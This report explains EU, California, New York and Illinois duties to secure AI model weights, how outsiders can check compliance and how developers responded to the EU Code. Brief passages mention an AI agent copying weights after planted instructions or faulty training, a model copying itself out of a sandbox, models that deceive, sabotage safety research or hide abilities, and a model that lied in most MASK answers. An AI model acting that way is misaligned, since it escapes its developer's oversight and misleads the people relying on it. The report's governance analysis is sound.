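# Legal duties to secure AI model weights: how compliance is checked and how developers responded

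## What the laws require and what has to be checked

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to protect their weights adequately. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure their weights and to follow what they publish. New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028. Because these duties differ, anyone judging a developer's compliance must first work out which ones apply.

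A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive. Anyone who steals it gets the product of an expensive training run, but lawmakers are mainly concerned about safety. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, which the thief can retrain until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One example is an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition includes risks from a developer's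 storage of a model, and theft is the obvious way a stored model could lead to harm.

Several kinds of attacker might try to steal the weights. Criminals could sell them, hold them to ransom or run the model without safeguards to commit fraud. Insiders already have legitimate access, so measures that keep outsiders out may not stop them. State intelligence services can spend years on one target, recruit employees and tamper with equipment before the developer receives it. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself, are a newer concern. An agent that writes code and runs jobs on the developer's systems may have credentials that give access to the weights. It could copy the weights because an outsider planted instructions in something it read, or because its training went wrong. California's weight clause covers transfer "by internal or external parties",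 but it is unclear whether an agent counts as a party. A separate clause on models that circumvent oversight during internal use probably covers copying by an agent.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, grades defences against such attackers on a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against professionals who look for easy targets. SL3 should hold against organised cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL4 against the ordinary operations of leading state cyber services. Only SL5 is meant to stop those services when the theft is a top priority for them. Neither the EU provision nor any of the three state laws sets a RAND level as its legal standard, but a checker can use the scale to ask which attackers a developer's "strong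 security" would stop.

### The duties and their dates

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not mention weights. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

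The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document, covers weights in its chapter on safety and security. Article 55 allows developers that formally agree to follow a chapter, called its signatories, to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Others may use different means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the Code's security commitment as one to protect models adequately against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout their lifecycle. The measures depend on a "Security Goal", in which the developer specifies the attackers it intends to stop. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, lists measures that include protecting unreleased model parameters (the weights), blocking unauthorised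 network access and guarding against insiders.

The American laws require developers to describe how they secure model weights in a published document. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier framework that describes how the developer approaches ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". New York's RAISE Act has the same clause, but its codified text (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists protections for model weights among the framework topics that become mandatory there in 2028.

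| Instrument | Security duty | Whom it binds | Date of effect | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before then, 2 August 2027 | AI Office of the European Commission, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
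| EU Code, security commitment | Set a Security Goal and take measures that meet it | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | AI Office, through Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the developer secures unreleased weights | Large frontier developers: a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
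| New York RAISE Act | As in California, described "in detail" | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly independent audit | Same thresholds | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for registration |

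SB 53's January date comes from California's ordinary rule that a statute takes effect on the first day of the year after its enactment, because the act doesn't set its own start date. The Illinois thresholds, registration duty and division of enforcement come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state senate passed it, so a checker should compare them with the signed act before relying on them.

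The European deadlines apply to each model separately. Under Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but a commentary on Article 111 that includes the new dates still gives August 2027 for these models. A developer that released one model in June 2025 and another in October 2025 must therefore already provide adequate protection for the second, but not yet for the first. The two sets of weights may well be stored on the same servers, in which case securing the newer model would also do much to secure the older one.

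### Three questions for a checker

Checking compliance means establishing whether the developer has a legal duty to secure its model weights, whether what it promised to do is adequate, and whether it did what it promised. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another, and each requires different evidence.

Whether a duty binds a developer depends largely on numbers that outsiders rarely see. To apply the American laws, a checker needs to know how much computing power was used to train the model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and how much revenue the developer and its affiliates had in the preceding calendar year. A fast-growing company can therefore become a large frontier developer on January 1 without training anything new. The European computing threshold is ten times lower, and Article 55 contains no revenue test. A company with $200 million in revenue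 and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would presumably have to provide adequate security in the EU. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have no duty to publish a framework.

California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions each year and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and requires the responsible office to publish a list of developers that have filed one. The Illinois senate text provides for a similar list. These lists help identify who is covered, but a developer that wrongly believes it is exempt will not appear on them.

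The central question under Article 55 is whether a provider's security is "adequate". A provider could follow its own security policy to the letter and still break the law because the policy was too weak. Signatories to the Code recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This narrows the judgment somewhat, but a checker still has to decide whether the Security Goal is high enough for what the model can do, and then whether the measures would meet it. If a developer aims only to stop criminal groups and succeeds, its goal may still be too low for a model that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

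Under California's law, the main thing to check is whether the developer did what its framework promised. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" weight security, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. A large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a compliant framework, fails to follow the one it published, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. For example, if a framework promises that two people must approve every export of weights but one engineer can export them alone, the developer has failed to comply with its framework, even if no one stole anything. If the developer had promised only "appropriate access controls", a checker would struggle to show a breach.

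This gives developers a reason to promise little. Still, a framework must cover weight security, how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations. These clauses require the developer to describe its own review, but they don't require an outside finding that its security is good enough. New York's "in detail" requirement should make the emptiest descriptions harder to defend. The state's office, which has the power to make rules, and the courts will have to decide how much detail is enough.

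New York has enacted both kinds of law. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", as summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A checker would have had to judge whether the protections were reasonable. A month earlier, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued that a reasonableness duty would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public, and that SB 53 lacked one. But the governor had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced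 it with California's model. Another New York State Senate bill would bring back part of the adequacy question by requiring regulations, no later than July 2028, that set minimum standards for frameworks.

All three states require a yearly review of the framework, and a developer that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A checker should therefore compare what the developer did on a given day with the version in force that day, so it helps to keep dated copies. A developer that openly weakens a commitment and then follows the weaker version has not broken the American laws on that ground alone. In the EU, the same change could make the developer's protection inadequate.

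### Why outsiders struggle to check weight security

Much of the evidence is secret because a precise account of where the weights are, who can reach them and which alarms guard them would help someone steal them. The American laws let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader of the public version may therefore learn that a passage on network controls was redacted and why, which helps in deciding what to request later but not in judging the controls.

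A theft may also go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so customers see no change in the model. Any traces are in logs that the developer keeps, and an insider or a skilled intruder may be able to alter them. A state agency that runs the stolen model on its own computers has good reason to keep the theft secret. The absence of any known theft therefore gives outsiders only weak evidence of good security. The evidence is weakest on security against the attackers at the top of RAND's scale, because they are also the best at hiding what they have done.

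Incident reporting fills only part of this gap. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results, and the New York law and the Illinois senate text use the same condition. If a developer in these states discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model, these provisions would not require it to tell the state unless someone had been hurt or another reporting ground applied. Employees may also provide information. California protects staff responsible for managing such risks when they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and this seems to cover security engineers who guard the weights.

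A known theft of model weights does not by itself prove that the developer broke the law. SB 53 sets no penalty for the loss itself, and a developer that followed a sound framework may still lose its weights to a stronger attacker. Article 55 requires adequate protection, not a guarantee against theft. Under either law, whoever checks compliance has to examine what the developer had in place before the theft, and the developer holds most of those records.

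## Which developers signed which chapters of the EU Code

Article 55 binds a developer whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice, but signing affects how it can demonstrate compliance. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories and noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers weights. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern separate duties under Article 53 of the AI Act to document models and respect copyright.

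| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Refused | Refused |
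| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The European Commission notes a partial signature only for xAI, so the table counts every other listed developer as having signed all three chapters. This assumption is less certain for the smaller companies on the full list, because the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code makes the Safety and Security chapter optional for providers that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. Anyone checking one of those companies can ask to see the form it signed.

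A developer missing from the Commission's list may still have signed, because the Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to it, and new names can take time to appear. The Chinese developers' absence therefore doesn't quite prove that they refused. Article 55 binds them if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not they signed.

Meta's position is clearer because the company announced it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported on 1 August 2025 that xAI had signed and Meta had declined. Thirteen months later, the Commission's list showed no change in either company's position.

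### What the companies said

In their published reasons, the developers complained about copyright, legal uncertainty, delay and the disclosure of trade secrets, but not about protecting model weights as such. Of these complaints, only the disclosure of trade secrets has much to do with security.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025) and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Reuters, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). He also thought the Code could slow AI progress in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

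Kaplan's argument about scope is not very persuasive on weight security. The Code's security commitment, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, largely repeats the wording of Article 55. An appendix is much more detailed than the Act. For example, it lists a check at least every six months on who and what may access unreleased weights, and periodic tests of staff integrity. Meta could reasonably argue that the Act requires neither. But a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so signing would not have required Meta to adopt these particular controls.

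xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a post on X quoted by Outlook Business, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the AI Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI thus accepted the chapter on weight security while rejecting much of the rest.

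Google signed despite similar worries. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the Code would promote Europeans' access to secure AI tools, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and deploying models in Europe. Google didn't say which requirements would expose trade secrets, but one candidate is the Model Report, in which signatories must describe all their security measures to the AI Office. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to. The worry is understandable because such details could help a thief. However, the report goes to a regulator, and the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only as necessary.

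OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code if the EU's AI Board approved it. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presents the Code as a framework for complying with the AI Act and says it reinforces the company's existing safety measures. Much of the announcement concerns OpenAI's plans to expand in Europe. Anthropic said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also praised flexible standards, citing a recent change to its Responsible Scaling Policy that clarified which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard covers. The example is relevant to weight security because signatories have similar freedom when they set their Security Goal. A developer can use that freedom to respond to new threats, or to leave out an attacker that would be expensive to defend against.

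Mistral's reasons for signing are less clear. The French company agreed to sign before OpenAI did, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But The Decoder reported that Mistral and other European companies had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, so its signature doesn't show that it was happy with the law's timetable. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign once it had read the documents, and that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

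### How signing changes the assessment

The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. It matters legally because the European Commission says that, for providers that adhere to the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they do what the Code requires. A signatory and the AI Office can thus work from the same list of security objectives without first having to agree on what "adequate" security involves.

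Signing doesn't guarantee that a provider complies with the Act. According to the Code's statement of objectives, in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could presumably still find a signatory's protection inadequate, for example if the company had set its Security Goal too low for its model's capabilities.

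A provider gets the Code's benefits only for the chapters it signs. xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, but on weight security it can rely on the Code just as OpenAI or Google can. A provider that does not sign the Safety and Security chapter has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. It also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

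This limits what Meta gained by refusing to sign. Meta can argue that Article 55 requires less than the Code does, and it has not promised to follow the Code's procedures. But if the AI Office expects a gap analysis, it will still compare Meta's security with the Code, and Meta would have to defend each difference without the legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

### What Meta would have to produce

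If the AI Office asked Meta how it protected the weights of a new model with systemic risk, Meta would first need to establish when those weights needed protection. Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model's weights until it makes them available for public download or securely deletes them. Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models and can no longer protect those from theft. For a model it planned to release, it would still have to explain how it protected the weights before release. Without that protection, a thief could take a version that Meta had not finished testing, or one that it later decided was too dangerous to publish.

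The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it could not simply claim this exemption, but it could make the same argument about Article 55.

Meta would then have to say whom its security was meant to stop. A signatory's Security Goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers it expects, and must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. Meta could look for an equivalent in its Frontier AI Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with the Code's commitments, dates version 1.1 of that document to 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan announced the refusal. An internal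 threat assessment could fill any gaps, and would be more convincing if Meta's security team had used it to choose their controls than if Meta had written it after the AI Office's request arrived.

The answer would mostly compare Meta's controls with the Code's. The first two columns below give some of the Code's objectives and the measures it lists for them. The third gives examples of evidence Meta could offer, though the Code doesn't prescribe these particular records.

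| Objective in the Code | Measure listed in the Code | Evidence Meta could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal registry of devices and locations | The registry, with the results of a search for unlisted copies |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts when someone copies weights to such a device | Alert records and the result of a test copy |
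| Keep stored or moving weights unreadable to outsiders | Encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys in a secure hardware module | System settings and records of who can use the keys |
| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation of people and programs, checked at least every six months | The latest access list and the two most recent reviews |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems | Tests in which a model tried to reach systems outside its sandbox |
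| Find weaknesses in access controls | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the defences | The testers' reports and proof that Meta fixed what they found |

Meta would not necessarily break the law by departing from the Code. Suppose it reviewed access to its weights once a year instead of every six months, as the Code specifies. If every permission expired after 30 days unless a manager renewed it, Meta could argue that it removed unnecessary access faster than the Code's review would. Without short-lived permissions or frequent reviews, it would have to explain why former project members could keep access for so long.

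Finally, Meta would have to explain why its controls together were enough to stop the attackers it had identified. Signatories must give this explanation in their Model Reports, and state how far their measures follow relevant international standards or guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights. Meta could use the same guidance.

A signatory would have to supply much of this material anyway. The Code requires it to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Meta therefore has more choice over the form and timing of its answer because it refused the Code, but it must still document its security.

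### What a signature proves

A signature shows that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, has promised that the company will follow the Code. The European Commission described signatures as a signal of providers' "intent to adhere" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider doesn't have to pass a security inspection before signing.

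The AI Office acknowledged in its FAQ that signatories might not have every control in place at the start, and gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example. It said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment, and would regard these companies as acting in good faith. A developer could therefore appear on the first public list in August 2025 while still building the controls it had promised. The European Commission's reason for this leniency was that the Code had only just appeared. That reason is much weaker now, but the FAQ gives no date when it stops applying.

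A company that follows the Code fully may still lack some of the listed controls, because signatories can introduce measures in stages as their models become more capable. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign again if the Code changes. A checker should therefore record which version a developer had signed on the date in question, then check which measures it was due to have in place by then.

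OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the Code, provides more detail to check than the company's signature does. It states that OpenAI protects weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. But its security chapter doesn't name the outside attackers these controls are meant to stop, so the public can't judge whether the controls are strong enough. The framework is also OpenAI's own description, so finding out whether one engineer could still copy the weights alone would require examining the approval records and attempting to copy them.

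## Checking a developer's own account of its security

Outsiders checking weight security usually start with the developer's own documents, because they can read them without permission. Most of the content is self-attestation, meaning that the developer states that it meets a requirement and no outside party has checked. Such a statement is useful if a checker can work out what would make it false.

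### How to read a framework

The checker first collects the developer's frontier framework, the system cards for its recent models and any statement that it complies with a law or code. System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they can serve as the transparency reports SB 53 requires, in which a large developer discloses its risk assessments, any involvement of outside evaluators and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but Google and Anthropic have since replaced the versions listed there.

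A reviewer also needs to know which document the law applies to. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Some of its most exact statements about weights are in a third document, the announcement of its ASL-3 protections. It describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Unless the compliance framework repeats these controls, Anthropic could drop one without breaching its duty to follow that framework.

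The checker then copies out and sorts every sentence relevant to who can reach, copy or alter the weights, including sentences about staff screening and network limits.

| Kind of sentence | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | Someone with access to the developer's systems and records could find it false | OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default where it runs its models |
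| Statement of intent | The developer describes what it will do or expects to do | xAI will review its Security Goal at least once a year |
| Description too general to fail | No finding would clearly contradict it | OpenAI manages access "tightly" |

A statement of intent can be checked once its deadline passes. OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so from January 2027 a checker can ask for the first assessment. Words such as "may" and "appropriate" need particular attention because they can make an apparent promise impossible to break.

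Finally, the checker notes any redactions and the reasons given for them, and compares the testable claims with what the developer later did. Evidence can come from system cards, incident reports, court filings, employees' accounts and later versions of the framework. It helps to write beside each claim the record that would contradict it. For example, a log entry showing that one person alone approved access to weights would contradict a promise that several people must approve it.

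### Two frameworks compared

Checking OpenAI's and Google's current frameworks produces very different results. OpenAI's has a security chapter with a table of controls. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate document for legal compliance, so a checker would start with the framework.

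The count below includes each control once, however often the developer mentions it, and leaves out anything the developer says it "may" do. For Google, it also draws on remarks outside the security section.

| Area | OpenAI's testable claims | Google's testable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Encryption in storage; encryption in transit; continuous monitoring; multi-factor authentication; multi-party approval; detailed logging | Access restrictions |
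| Hosting sites | Physical access controls; inspections | None |
| Access through software | Authorised staff only; regular reviews; rate limits; monitoring | None |
| Insiders and the models themselves | Staff screening; regular training; monitoring for unusual activity; sandboxed models; restricted outgoing connections | Background checks |
| Testing and response | Red-teaming; penetration tests; vulnerability scans; SOC 2 Type II audits; ISO 27001 certification; vulnerability disclosure programmes; round-the-clock incident response | Penetration tests |
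| Total | 24 | 3 |

Another reader might split or merge a few of these, but not enough to close the gap.

Google's three claims all come from outside its main passage on security. In that passage, Google says it uses "state-of-the-art" security and refers to RAND's levels. It also defines its own level, Security Level 2+, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock searches for intruders. In a footnote, Google says it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures RAND lists. Google could therefore have no insider-risk team without breaking a promise.

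Google recommends these levels as the minimum that the whole AI field should apply to models with certain dangerous capabilities, but its framework does not require Google to apply them to its own models. Google can instead decide that a model's existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. The GovAI researcher describes the new version as committing Google to a higher security standard for misuse risks. That seems too strong, since Google could keep a model below Security Level 2+ and still follow its framework if it had judged the existing security adequate.

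OpenAI's claims have gaps too. It gives multi-party approval as an example of its access controls but does not specify how many people must approve, for which actions, or whether the rule covers every copy of the weights. A checker could establish fairly easily whether OpenAI encrypts stored weights. But OpenAI states no interval for its "regular" reviews of access, so a checker would have to argue about whether a review every two years is regular. OpenAI also writes that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access, which does not commit it to doing either.

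The count measures how much a developer has written that evidence could contradict, not how secure the developer is. Google may well have every control on OpenAI's list. Google also says more about whom it wants to stop, while OpenAI doesn't specify which outside attackers it has in mind. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, but it recommends only Security Level 2+ for such a model, partly because stronger security would slow innovation. Someone judging whether Google's protection is adequate under Article 55 can dispute that reasoning.

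xAI's documents show why a statement of legal compliance adds little to such a count. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) declared that the document complied with SB 53. A reader can partly test this by looking for the ten topics the law requires, but the answer reveals nothing about whether xAI's controls work. The version of 30 June 2026 gives a checker more to ask for. In it, xAI (2026) undertakes to maintain a documented Security Goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. It also bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard on which defence contractors have long assessed themselves.

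### What makes the statements binding

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework and separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to encrypt all stored weights, and an inspector finds an unencrypted backup. The backup is evidence that the developer failed to follow its framework, whatever its executives believed. If an executive knew about the backup and still announced that the company encrypted every copy, the company would probably also have broken the ban on false statements.

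An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments to the bill. The exception protects only statements, so it would not excuse the unencrypted backup itself. It is also unlikely to reward a developer for not looking closely at its own systems, because a developer that had never searched for stray copies would struggle to show that its announcement was reasonable. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, presumably including the typo in OpenAI's promise of "27/7/365" incident response.

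California's ban on false statements may also apply to statements outside a developer's framework. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. A checker can sort a voluntary account like this as they would a framework, setting aside whatever the framework already contains. A claim to "align" with the Code is hard to disprove by itself, because a company could broadly align with it while departing from several measures. But if a developer misdescribed its catastrophic risks in such an account, California could arguably treat that as a false statement.

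The law's redaction rules affect how much a developer chooses to write. Inside Global Tech (2025) quotes wording that lets developers redact transparency reports to comply with other laws, as well as to protect secrets and security. Neither OpenAI nor Google marks a redaction in its security passage. If a developer writes down exactly who must approve an export of weights and then redacts the details, it must still keep the full text, which an investigator could later request. There is no such text to request when the developer writes only "strong access controls". A detailed but partly redacted framework can therefore be better evidence than a general one that is fully public.

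### Who stands behind the statement

Someone inside the company has to know whether its account of its security is true, so Commitment 8 of the EU Code requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret the commitment, identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

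For weight security, a board or board committee would provide oversight by questioning whether the protection is good enough. The manager who runs the controls, such as the chief information security officer, would own the risk and answer for it. Risk staff would support that manager and monitor the work. Someone else, perhaps an internal auditor, would provide assurance by examining the controls and telling the board whether they are adequate. If the manager who runs the controls also certifies that they work, the board has no independent opinion of them.

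Signatories must describe this allocation in the Safety and Security Framework they prepare under the Code. They must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission study focuses on the allocation of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. A checker could use it to ask who last reported to the board on weight security, and whether that person also managed the controls.

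OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's framework mentions legal and compliance reviews, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for weight security or who gives the board independent assurance about it. Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities across all levels, but it doesn't name any of the people or committees. The GovAI researcher criticises this section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

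Because of these omissions, the public can't tell whose knowledge supports the claims about weights. The omissions don't prove that either company has broken Commitment 8, since a public document may be only a summary of what a signatory gives the AI Office.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Although the dispute concerned safeguards against misbehaviour by the model rather than weight security, the group used the same method of comparing a promise with a later document.

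OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, and that it was activating the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued the High classification also required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

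OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

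The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's explanation is a plausible account of what it intended. But if a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, its duty to follow the framework constrains it much less. Real ambiguity would help OpenAI argue that any misleading statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would help less against the charge that OpenAI had not followed its framework, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover that charge.

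The same accusation would be harder to make now, because OpenAI has since designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. In that framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations but does not link particular safeguards to a model's cyber tier. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI said the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

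### What a reader can and cannot detect

Gallagher describes similar cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The account draws on the Midas Project's own tracking and so gives the accuser's side, but much of the evidence is public. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones.

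xAI's case involved a plainer rule. In August 2025 the company set a limit under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this was not a breach of the Californian law.

Outsiders could find these apparent conflicts by comparing the developers' published rules with visible scores or safeguards. They can make fewer such comparisons for weight security. They can notice when a framework omits a required topic, two documents contradict each other, or an annual assessment is overdue, and a theft that becomes public may reveal more. But developers rarely publish the access logs, test results or lists of stored copies that would show whether a control works from day to day.

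A developer's security framework could read the same whether or not its safeguards work. For example, a developer might require two people to approve every copy of its weights, but use software that accepts approvals from two accounts belonging to the same administrator. The developer might not know about the flaw, so its statement could be sincere but wrong. References to outside audits help only if those audits covered the right systems. A checker would learn little about the security of OpenAI's weights from its SOC 2 audits and ISO certification, for example, unless their scope included the places where OpenAI stores the weights.

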